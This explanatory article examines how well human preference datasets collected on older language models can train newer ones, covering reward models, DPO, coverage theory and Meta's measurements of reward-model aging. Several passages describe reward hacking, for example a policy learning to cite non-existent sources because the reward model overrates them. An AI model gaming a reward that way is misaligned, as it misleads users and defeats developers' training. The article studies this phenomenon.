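# Whether human preference data collected on earlier language models can still guide later ones

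## What is a preference dataset, and how does it age?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about text that language models have written. Each entry, called a preference comparison, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the judge preferred. Developers use these datasets because, for most tasks, people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one or define "good" in a formula. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons so that it gives any response a score meant to predict human preference. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Papers call the language model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

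A preference dataset contains responses from the models available when people judged them. Developers keep using the same dataset to train newer models, mainly because collecting new judgments is expensive. *StalePO* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes a business that translates millions of text segments a month. Such a business cannot pay people to correct new output each time it changes the underlying model, so its preference data nearly always comes from an earlier system.

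### One comparison

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the largest recent human preference datasets open to the public are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer 3* contains 40,476 comparisons, and its page shows one in full. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that takes a line of text, reverses the order of the words, reverses the letters within each word, and then inserts the first letter of each word between each pair of letters.

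Response 1 does the reversals and inserts a letter, but it uses the first letter of the reversed word. Response 2 only does the reversals, because the line that should insert letters rejoins each word unchanged. Given "cat", Response 1 produces "ttatc" and Response 2 produces "tac". On the more natural reading of the prompt, the right answer is "tcacc".

Three annotators scored the pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They gave −1, −3 and −2, and the overall label is −2. Their reasons differed more than their scores. One wrote that response 1 needed improvement but came closer to the expected result, while another wrote that it followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly. In separate written feedback on the same program, one annotator called the inserted letter a mistake, and another called the code fully correct and blamed the ambiguous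 prompt. The overall label does not resolve these disagreements. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in such data is often just the better of the alternatives shown, and both may be wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA made these records. For each prompt, the researchers collected responses from two different models, out of 17 that were popular in August 2024. Three to five people scored each pair. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the record if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and could search the internet but not consult a language model. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. So when the JavaScript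 record was released in March 2025, its prompt was at least two years old, while its responses came from models that were popular the previous summer.

### From the comparison to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline before proposing a shortcut. In that pipeline, both responses in a pair come from the model that developers are about to train, which has already been trained on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People label the pairs, and the labels must then be converted into a form a training algorithm can use.

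The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores, $s_1=r^*(x,y_1)$ and $s_2=r^*(x,y_2)$:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Nobody can observe $r^*$. Developers therefore fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a neural network with parameters $\phi$, by minimising

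$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],\qquad \Delta_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, $\Delta_\phi$ the gap between their scores, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average, taken here over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the first JavaScript program a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$, and this comparison adds $-\log 0.69=0.37$ to the loss. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training widens the gap in favor of the program people preferred; at a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. The comparison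 therefore doesn't show whether either program is good or where a third would rank.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$) on the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

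The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and the penalty is $\beta$ times this average. If the policy has become 20 times likelier than the reference to write a certain program, the log ratio for that program is $\log 20\approx 3$ nats. With $\beta=0.1$, this subtracts 0.3 from the program's score, reducing a 2.0 to 1.7.

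The reward model's loss is averaged over the responses in $\mathcal{D}$, which people judged, whereas the policy's objective is averaged over responses the policy writes. Every step of policy training therefore uses the reward model to score text that no annotator saw. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who laid out this approach as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted reward models to be accurate on such text, but conceded that machine learning models typically predict well only on inputs like those they trained on.

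The KL penalty is partly a response to this difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from the dataset. This makes no difference in the textbook pipeline, where the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. It matters when developers reuse old comparisons to train a new model, because the penalty then keeps the policy close to a model that generated none of those responses.

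Direct preference optimization (DPO), the shortcut, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$ and $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute cheaply. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

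$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad u_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the score the policy itself implies for a response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the JavaScript comparison gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of response 1 by 4 nats over the reference and lowers that of response 2 by 4, the implied scores with $\beta=0.1$ are 0.4 and −0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives the same 0.69 probability as before.

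The whole average is now taken over $\mathcal{D}$, and the policy generates no text during training. Each update pushes the policy toward the recorded preferred response and away from the other, so old responses directly affect the new model. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would want to run DPO on public datasets without having the model that produced the responses. They recommended first training the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. This brings the model closer to the data, but also closer to the old model's level of quality.

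### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy for a given update if it comes from the most recent version of the policy. Hardly any human comparisons could meet this definition, since the policy changes with every update and people take days or weeks to label a batch. Lambert says that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses that come from the current family of models, such as the checkpoint that the next stage of training will start from. In this sense, comparisons are off-policy if their responses come from any other model, including an earlier version. The HelpSteer record is off-policy for almost every model one might train on it. Even if that model were one of the 17 source models, it would have written at most one response in each pair.

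The terms "online" and "offline" are easily confused with "on-policy" and "off-policy". *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes online preference learning, which trains on samples from the policy, as the original RLHF does, from offline learning, which uses a fixed set of samples, as DPO does. RLHF with an old reward model is online in this sense, because the policy keeps producing new responses for scoring. But the human comparisons used to train that reward model may be entirely off-policy, so one has to check where the judged responses came from separately from where the responses scored in training came from.

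### Four ways of aging

A dataset that nobody touches can still lose its fit in four ways.

Its responses may cease to resemble the policy's. Lambert notes that models differ in the patterns of what they write, which is why comparisons from a close relative of the policy serve better. The old label remains true of the old pair. But a reward model fitted to the programs of 2024 has to judge programs with another structure or at another length, and the dataset's coverage, meaning how far its responses include those the policy is likely to write, has shrunk. (Why scores go wrong where coverage is thin needs an argument of its own.)

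Its preferred responses may also become worse than what the policy writes. *StalePO* defines this formally. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be a set of quality dimensions, $Q_k(x,y)$ the quality of response $y$ on dimension $k$, and $y_b$ a response from the current policy. The dataset is stale for that policy if, in a non-negligible fraction of examples, the old preferred response $y_w$ beats $y_b$ on a small subset of the dimensions and loses to it on all the others. The definition suits translation, where editors correct a machine's draft and so keep much of the old system's wording. It also fits the JavaScript case, where Response 1 rejects input of more than 20 words. A newer program that gets the encryption right but omits this check would be better on the main point and worse on a minor one. "Stale data" also has a broader meaning that includes comparisons whose responses differ from the policy's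 but aren't worse.

Drifting apart and falling behind often happen together, but either can happen without the other. A round of fine-tuning can change a model's style without changing its quality. A model could also repeat response 1 almost word for word but replace `reversedWord[0]` with `word[0]`, which would make the program correct.

The prompts in a preference dataset also become dated. Wang and colleagues observe that the datasets of 2022 and 2023 mostly contain simple requests, in keeping with what models could do then, and that people who used to ask for short code snippets now ask for help with complex coding and debugging. The average context was 711 characters long in NVIDIA's previous dataset and 2,638 in HelpSteer3. The prompts may also have been a poor match for deployment from the start. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations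 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the conversations developers collect for feedback need not closely match any particular distribution, including that of deployment.

Finally, people's standards change. Casper and colleagues say one basic limit of reward models is that human preferences depend on context and change over time. Even a change in preferred coding style can make labels out of date, however similar the old and new responses are. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to consider whether code had enough comments to be readable. A developer who later wants terse code would give different instructions and get different labels on the same pairs.

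New prompts and new standards would cause problems even if a developer never replaced the model. Whether comparisons from earlier models can guide later ones is therefore mainly a question about what happens when the policy's responses become different from, or better than, those in the dataset. Casper and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to collect new labels after a certain amount of policy training, though how often to do so and at what cost are separate questions.

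### What it means for old labels to anchor a model

A reward model gives a score to any text, so training on it always rewards something. Old human labels anchor a later model when they still determine which of two new outputs gets the higher reward. For example, two new versions of the JavaScript program might both be correct, but only one has comments. If annotators in 2024 often favoured commented code, and the reward model ranks the commented version higher because of that, then their judgments still determine the ranking of programs written later. If the two versions instead differ only in how they treat accented letters, and no old comparison bore on anything similar, the reward model will still rank one above the other. But that ranking will come from how the network happens to generalize beyond its data, or from what its base model learned before it was trained on any human labels.

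## Why would a reward model trained on old comparisons misjudge new outputs?

Fitting a reward model to old comparisons produces the model that best predicts preferences, on average, for the responses in those comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a different reward model is generally best for a later policy's responses, and why more comparisons of the old kind don't help.

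### The best model for old responses

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the reward model's loss averaged over labelled pairs of responses that policy $\pi$ writes. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the old pairs and $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ a later policy. Among all the reward models that the chosen network can represent (the model class), each policy has a best one:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{old}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(\phi),\qquad \phi_{\mathrm{new}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}(\phi)$$

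With unlimited old comparisons, training would arrive at $\phi_{\mathrm{old}}$. But policy training needs scores for the responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ writes, and on those $\phi_{\mathrm{new}}$ has the lowest loss by definition. So

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}(\phi_{\mathrm{old}})\ \geq\ \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}(\phi_{\mathrm{new}})$$

More old comparisons bring the fitted model closer to $\phi_{\mathrm{old}}$. They do nothing to bring $\phi_{\mathrm{old}}$ closer to $\phi_{\mathrm{new}}$.

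The inequality is almost trivially true, since no model can beat the best one, so the argument depends on when the two sides differ. They are equal if the two policies are the same, which in RLHF typically holds only for the first training step. They are also equal if one reward model in the class matches people's true preferences everywhere and the old pairs single it out, because that model then minimises both losses. The argument therefore also needs the assumption, which Ackermann and colleagues state explicitly, that the true human reward function generally lies outside the model class. Statisticians call such a class misspecified. They call the change in responses covariate shift, because the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels (here, what people prefer) stays the same.

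Errors in the reward model pass to the policy, because every update uses its scores. Even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training, the policy may not reach the best one available. "May" is the right word here. The paper gives an upper bound on the gap, with terms that don't shrink as data grows, and such a bound allows for a lasting gap without proving that there is one. (The remedy that the paper goes on to test gives more weight to old pairs that the new policy has become likelier to write.)

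### An example with answer length

A made-up case shows a gap that does last. Suppose people like answers of about 300 words, and an answer of $\ell$ words has the true score $-\big((\ell-300)/100\big)^2$. It loses 1 point at 200 or 400 words and 4 points at 100 or 500. The old policy's answers run from 100 to 250 words. The reward model is linear, so it multiplies length by a single slope learned in training.

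In every old pair, the longer answer is closer to 300 words, so most people prefer it. If the old lengths are spread evenly over their range, the best slope is about 2.5 points per 100 words. The later policy writes answers of 400 to 700 words.

| Lengths compared (words) | People who prefer the longer answer | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 (old) | 85% | 78% |
| 150 and 200 (old) | 78% | 78% |
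| 200 and 250 (old) | 68% | 78% |
| 400 and 500 (new) | 5% | 92% |
| 600 and 700 (new) | 0.1% | 92% |

The linear model agrees with the majority on every pair of old answers, so testing it on held-out old comparisons would not detect a problem. On new answers, it disagrees with the majority on every pair. The slope it learned from the old data is 2.5 points per 100 words, while the best slope for the new answers is about −4.6. For a pair of 400 and 500 words, the expected loss is 2.46 with the old slope and 0.23 with the best one. Even a coin flip would do better than the old slope, with a loss of 0.69. A million more old comparisons would only make the estimate of 2.5 more precise, and a policy trained against this model will keep lengthening its answers.

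If the reward model has a second term, proportional to the square of the length, it can represent the true curve and learn it from the same old pairs. In those pairs, the preference for the longer answer weakens from 85% to 78% to 68% as the answers get longer, so the gain from 50 extra words falls from 1.75 to 1.25 to 0.75 points. If the gain keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero at 300 words and is negative beyond that, as in the true curve.

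This requires enough labels to distinguish 78% from 68%. With 100 labels for each kind of pair, chance alone would move each percentage by four or five points, and the estimated peak could be far from 300.

### Does the class contain the truth?

A general theorem covers the second half of the example. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method behind the reward model's loss. They proved that if the class contains the truth, ordinary fitting on old data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. With $n$ old examples, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the extra loss on new inputs is at most

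$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the old data determine each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much each parameter matters for the loss on new inputs. The trace is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that the old data barely determine. But the trace does not depend on $n$, so the extra loss goes to zero as $n$ grows.

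One of their worked cases is logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. They moved the inputs a distance $r$ in a direction that has no effect on the labels, which gave a trace of about $d+r^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 10 parameters, a shift of 3 gives 19 and a shift of 30 gives 910, so the larger shift needs about 48 times as much old data for the same accuracy. This happens because the fitted weight on the irrelevant direction is never exactly zero, and a large shift multiplies that small error. By the same reasoning, a later policy could drift in a feature of style that nobody cares about, and the reward model could still score its outputs less accurately.

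Ge and colleagues also proved that in some misspecified cases, ordinary fitting keeps giving the wrong answer no matter how much data there is. This matters for real reward models only if they are misspecified, and the two papers disagree about whether they are. Ge and colleagues think large modern networks are expressive enough to make the problem approximately well specified, while Ackermann and colleagues assume they aren't.

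A small reward model may be unable to represent the true length curve, but a larger one may still misjudge new outputs. A network flexible enough to represent the true curve can also represent many others that match it from 100 to 250 words and then level off or keep rising, and old comparisons can't be used to tell which is right. The theorem excludes this situation by requiring the old data to determine every parameter, and Ge and colleagues list cases without that requirement as future work. Statistical theory also offers little guidance on models that are both very large and misspecified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes systematic studies of that combination as missing.

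### Low training error and high regret

The reward model in the length example was wrong about every new pair, but a policy can also do badly with a reward model that is almost always right. Ackermann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that under distribution shift a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that the trained policy gets much less true reward than the best available policy.

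Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 old answers are worth 5 points and the reward model scores them 5. The remaining answer cites a source that doesn't exist, so it is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 10. The reward model's average error on old answers is then only 0.01 points. But a policy that always cites invented sources would score 10 and be worth 0, for a regret of 5. The KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer certain adds $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats of KL divergence, which lowers the score by only 0.69 when $\beta=0.1$.

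The average error was small because the old policy seldom wrote the answer that the reward model overrated, but training then makes that answer common. This is worse than ordinary distribution shift, in which inputs change for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, compares this problem to feedback loops in adaptive data analysis, where an analyst's earlier results influence what the analyst examines next. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. If the two are correlated in the old data but not in deployment, optimisation can push the policy toward outputs that have the feature, such as length in the earlier example, but aren't acceptable.

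The amount of comparison data matters separately from how closely it resembles the policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an error bound that includes a term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs. More comparisons can improve the fit on the training data, while comparisons of outputs closer to the policy's can reduce the mismatch. The analysis gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two.

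### Global and partial coverage

The invented-source answer did so much harm because the new policy was 1,000 times likelier to write it than the old one. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage through this ratio. They assume that the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ wrote the responses in the dataset. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if

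$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\leq C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and response }y$$

"Every policy" includes, for each possible response, a policy that always writes that response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{469}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large. Partial coverage is a much weaker condition because it limits the ratio, by a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$.

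Song and colleagues proved that DPO and similar offline methods can't guarantee anything about the trained policy without global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose DPO produces a policy whose implied scores for those two responses are each 0.01 below the true rewards (on a scale where the best policy's implied scores equal the rewards). With $\beta=0.1$, this policy gives each of the two responses $e^{-0.1}=0.905$ times its probability under the best policy. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response, which nobody has judged.

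DPO's loss is the same for this policy as for the best one because it uses only the difference between the two scores. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective would be infinite, since the reference model never writes the third response. But DPO evaluates probabilities only on recorded responses, so its loss does not reflect the problem.

RLHF with a separate reward model needs only partial coverage, because the policy generates responses during training and the KL penalty applies to all of them. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model gets at least $-R$ and incurs no penalty, while a policy at KL divergence $D$ from it gets at most $R-\beta D$ after the penalty. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model, so its $D$ cannot exceed $2R/\beta$, and the old data need not cover policies beyond that distance. For both DPO and RLHF, the shortfall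 from the best policy is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the mean squared error of the scores on old responses. The constant $C$ is $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for DPO and $C_{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF, and $C_{\varepsilon}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

The drift in the counterexample also occurs in practice. Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and it ended with a KL divergence of 45 nats from its reference model. When they added a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples, with no new labels, the divergence fell to 27 nats. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42% to 46%.

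The guarantee for RLHF has limits. The old reward model, not people, scores the fresh responses. The permitted distance from the reference model can also be very large, reaching 40 nats when $R=2$ and $\beta=0.1$. A policy at that distance that writes a particular response half the time could be about $e^{80}$ times as likely to write it as the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially, but assume that $C_{\varepsilon}$ is reasonably small. The theorem also requires the data to come from the reference model, so it doesn't apply as stated when developers reuse old comparisons to train a new model.

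Data with poor coverage can still be useful, because a model's features can link responses that nobody judged to ones that people did. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the features of one are midway between those of the other two. A linear score must then change by the same amount from the first response to the middle one as from the middle one to the last, so comparing one pair gives information about the other. DPO can then raise the probability of the best response even though it isn't in the data. The squared term did the same for answer length, but both cases depend on having the right features.

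### Comparing two responses directly

Reward models score one response at a time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this design makes them depend on which model wrote the training responses. Their alternative is a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They argue that this design essentially avoids the dependence.

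With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, a model that sees both responses in a pair would learn the actual share of people who prefer the first, for every pair the data can contain. That share depends on the two texts and the people, regardless of which model wrote the texts. But a reward model has to compress a response's results against all others into one number. Munos and colleagues liken this number to an Elo rating in chess, which depends on the opponents a player has faced.

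They also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy that generated the response pairs when the Bradley–Terry formula cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly. In one of their examples, three people each rank responses A, B and C consistently, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

Suppose that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If an old policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for comparisons of its outputs are about 0.24 for A, 0 for C and −0.24 for B. The reward model therefore ranks A above C, although most people prefer C. For a later policy that mostly writes C and A, the best-fitting scores would put C first and A last. A larger network wouldn't fix this misspecification,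 because no set of single scores can represent a cycle of preferences. A preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how many people prefer the first, can record two thirds for each of the three pairs.

Munos and colleagues concede that the argument describes an ideal case. With finite data or an approximate network, the preference model can still depend on which policy wrote the responses, because its accuracy on a given pair depends on how much data it has on similar pairs. In the example, only 9% of old pairs compare A with C. A dataset of 100 comparisons would contain about nine of them, and the majority of nine judgments would favour the wrong response about one time in seven. A dataset of 10,000 would contain about 900, and the risk would be negligible. If the old policy never wrote C, a dataset of any size would contain no such pairs.

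The advantage of preference models is therefore clearest when the old and new policies write the same responses in different proportions. It doesn't extend to responses that the old policy almost never wrote. A preference model trained on answers of 100 to 250 words has no data on whether people prefer 400 words or 500, so it has to extrapolate, as a reward model does. Munos and colleagues expect that developers could keep a preference model from one round of training to the next and add comparisons of the updated policy's responses, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model completely.

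## How much accuracy do old reward models lose on newer models' outputs?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the annotator's preferred response the higher score, so random guessing scores 0.5. At Meta in late 2024, reward models lost half to three quarters of their accuracy advantage over guessing when tested on the next batch of comparisons, which was about a month newer than their latest training data.

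Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *CharacterFlywheel* while developing a chat model that plays characters users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They started from Llama 3.1 and went through 15 versions. They kept collecting comparisons, in which annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.

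### Four reward models on four batches

The team tested reward models from four dates on four batches of comparisons. Each model had been trained on every batch up to its date. In the "static" comparisons below, annotators read an existing conversation and judged alternative versions of its last reply.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Sept 23 batch | Oct 18 batch | Nov 18 batch | Dec 29 batch |
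|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model's accuracy drops 15 points on the first batch it was not trained on, then stays roughly level, and is no lower three months after its last training data than after one month. Most of what the model learned seems to have applied only to the batches it trained on, while a small remainder, which keeps accuracy 6 or 7 points above guessing, applied to all of them. This pattern seems to be a single drop rather than a gradual decay.

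The columns show that the later batches weren't simply harder. On the same October pairs, the September model scores 0.572 and the October model 0.721, so the October comparisons contained something learnable that the earlier ones lacked. But this didn't help on the November batch, where the October model does no better than the September model. Adding the November comparisons was more useful, raising accuracy on the December batch from 0.555 to 0.619.

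Accuracy was lower throughout on "interactive" comparisons, in which annotators chatted with a character themselves and judged its replies turn by turn. The September model scored 0.608 on its own batch but 0.503, 0.500 and 0.513 on the next three, no better than guessing. The October model fell from 0.644 to 0.510, and the November model from 0.628 to 0.546.

In the bottom row of the table, the December model, which was trained on all the data, does as well on September's pairs as on December's. One model would have had trouble fitting both sets if annotators' preferences had reversed between September and December, unless it could tell the batches apart. The old labels therefore seem to have remained valid for the old pairs, as the theory of covariate shift assumes. Nie and colleagues credit their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. The test did not include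 a reward model trained only on new comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the old comparisons still helped with new replies.

In describing this test, the team doesn't say whether it held back some comparisons from each batch for testing. If the models had seen the test pairs in training, the diagonal scores, where each model is tested on its own batch, would be too high. Memorization can't explain much of the effect, though, because a model that had memorized its interactive batch would score far above 0.608.

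### What else changed between batches

Meta released one new version of the chat model between each batch and the next: V10 on September 30, V11 on October 25 and V12 on November 25. However, each drop in the table can't be attributed to one model update alone, because the replies in a pair did not always come from the newest version. Some came from a pool of models, and others from a model prompted to rewrite a reply.

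The prompts changed too, because the team drew them from recent conversations and the product was changing. V9, released shortly before the September batch, could make images on request, and V10 could add them without being asked. A reward model trained on September's data had few conversations of that kind to learn from, if any. The questions that annotators answered also changed as new features and new faults appeared.

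The team collected some comparisons to expose the reward model's mistakes. For example, after finding that it favored English replies to Hindi prompts, they collected extra pairs to correct this. If such pairs went into one of the later batches, the previous reward model would do badly on them because they were chosen to target its mistakes. The team also removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from relying on these features. This made the remaining pairs harder for every model.

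Label noise is a different matter, because it lowers all the scores but can't easily produce the pattern. Suppose a reward model agrees with people's real preference on a share $a$ of pairs, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy $m$ then satisfies

$$m-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, every margin over guessing would shrink to 60% of its true size. The October model's 0.721 on its own batch would stand for a true accuracy of 0.87, and the September model's 0.572 on the same batch for 0.62. The old model would still have about a third of the new model's margin, and the true loss would be 25 points instead of 15. (Real errors are not random in this way, since annotators disagree most about close pairs, which reward models also find difficult.)

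This kind of data is very noisy. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user traffic. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. The same models scored 59% or 60% against one annotator's label, chosen at random, with or without training. So a reward model that scores in the high fifties on single labels can have learned more about what most people prefer than its score suggests.

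The labels also record an unusual preference, for engaging replies from an invented character. This has little in common with a preference for correct code or a faithful summary, and tastes in conversation may depend more on current style. Meta's table is good evidence that a reward model can become outdated within weeks in a live product, but weaker evidence of how fast this happens elsewhere or how much of the loss comes from the policy.

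### Reward scores and engagement in live use

Meta could also compare the reward model's ratings with user behavior. Before each release, the team computed a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old version's. After the release, a seven-day randomized test measured engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged) and engagement depth (how much active users engaged).

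| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They adopted a rule of keeping win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

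Their own results give the rule little support. V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful versions. V12 differed in that its win rate, as judged by the reward model, was 27 points higher on replies to ordinary users than on replies to Meta's own testers and annotators. A gap that large may be a better warning than a high score, although it has occurred only once. The fall in depth was also small, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6% to −0.2%.

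The team also ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest model's conversations and once with prompts from those of earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

This test used no old labels, but its prompts contained old model output. Each prompt was a partial conversation that included replies from the chat model of the time, and policies tend to copy the style of such replies. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model during training, the policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 steps. The team attributes this rise to the emojis already in the conversations. Old prompts can therefore lead a new model to copy an old model's style even if the reward model is up to date.

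### Changing only the policy

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 separated some of the factors that changed together at Meta. The models were small by current standards, so the experiments' designs matter more now than their exact numbers.

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) kept the standard of judgment fixed by writing it as a program. In one task, a response earned a point for each of 30 listed words it contained. In another, the model had to solve an arithmetic expression step by step, and lost points according to how far each step was from the correct one. Because the program could score any text, the researchers always knew which of two responses was better.

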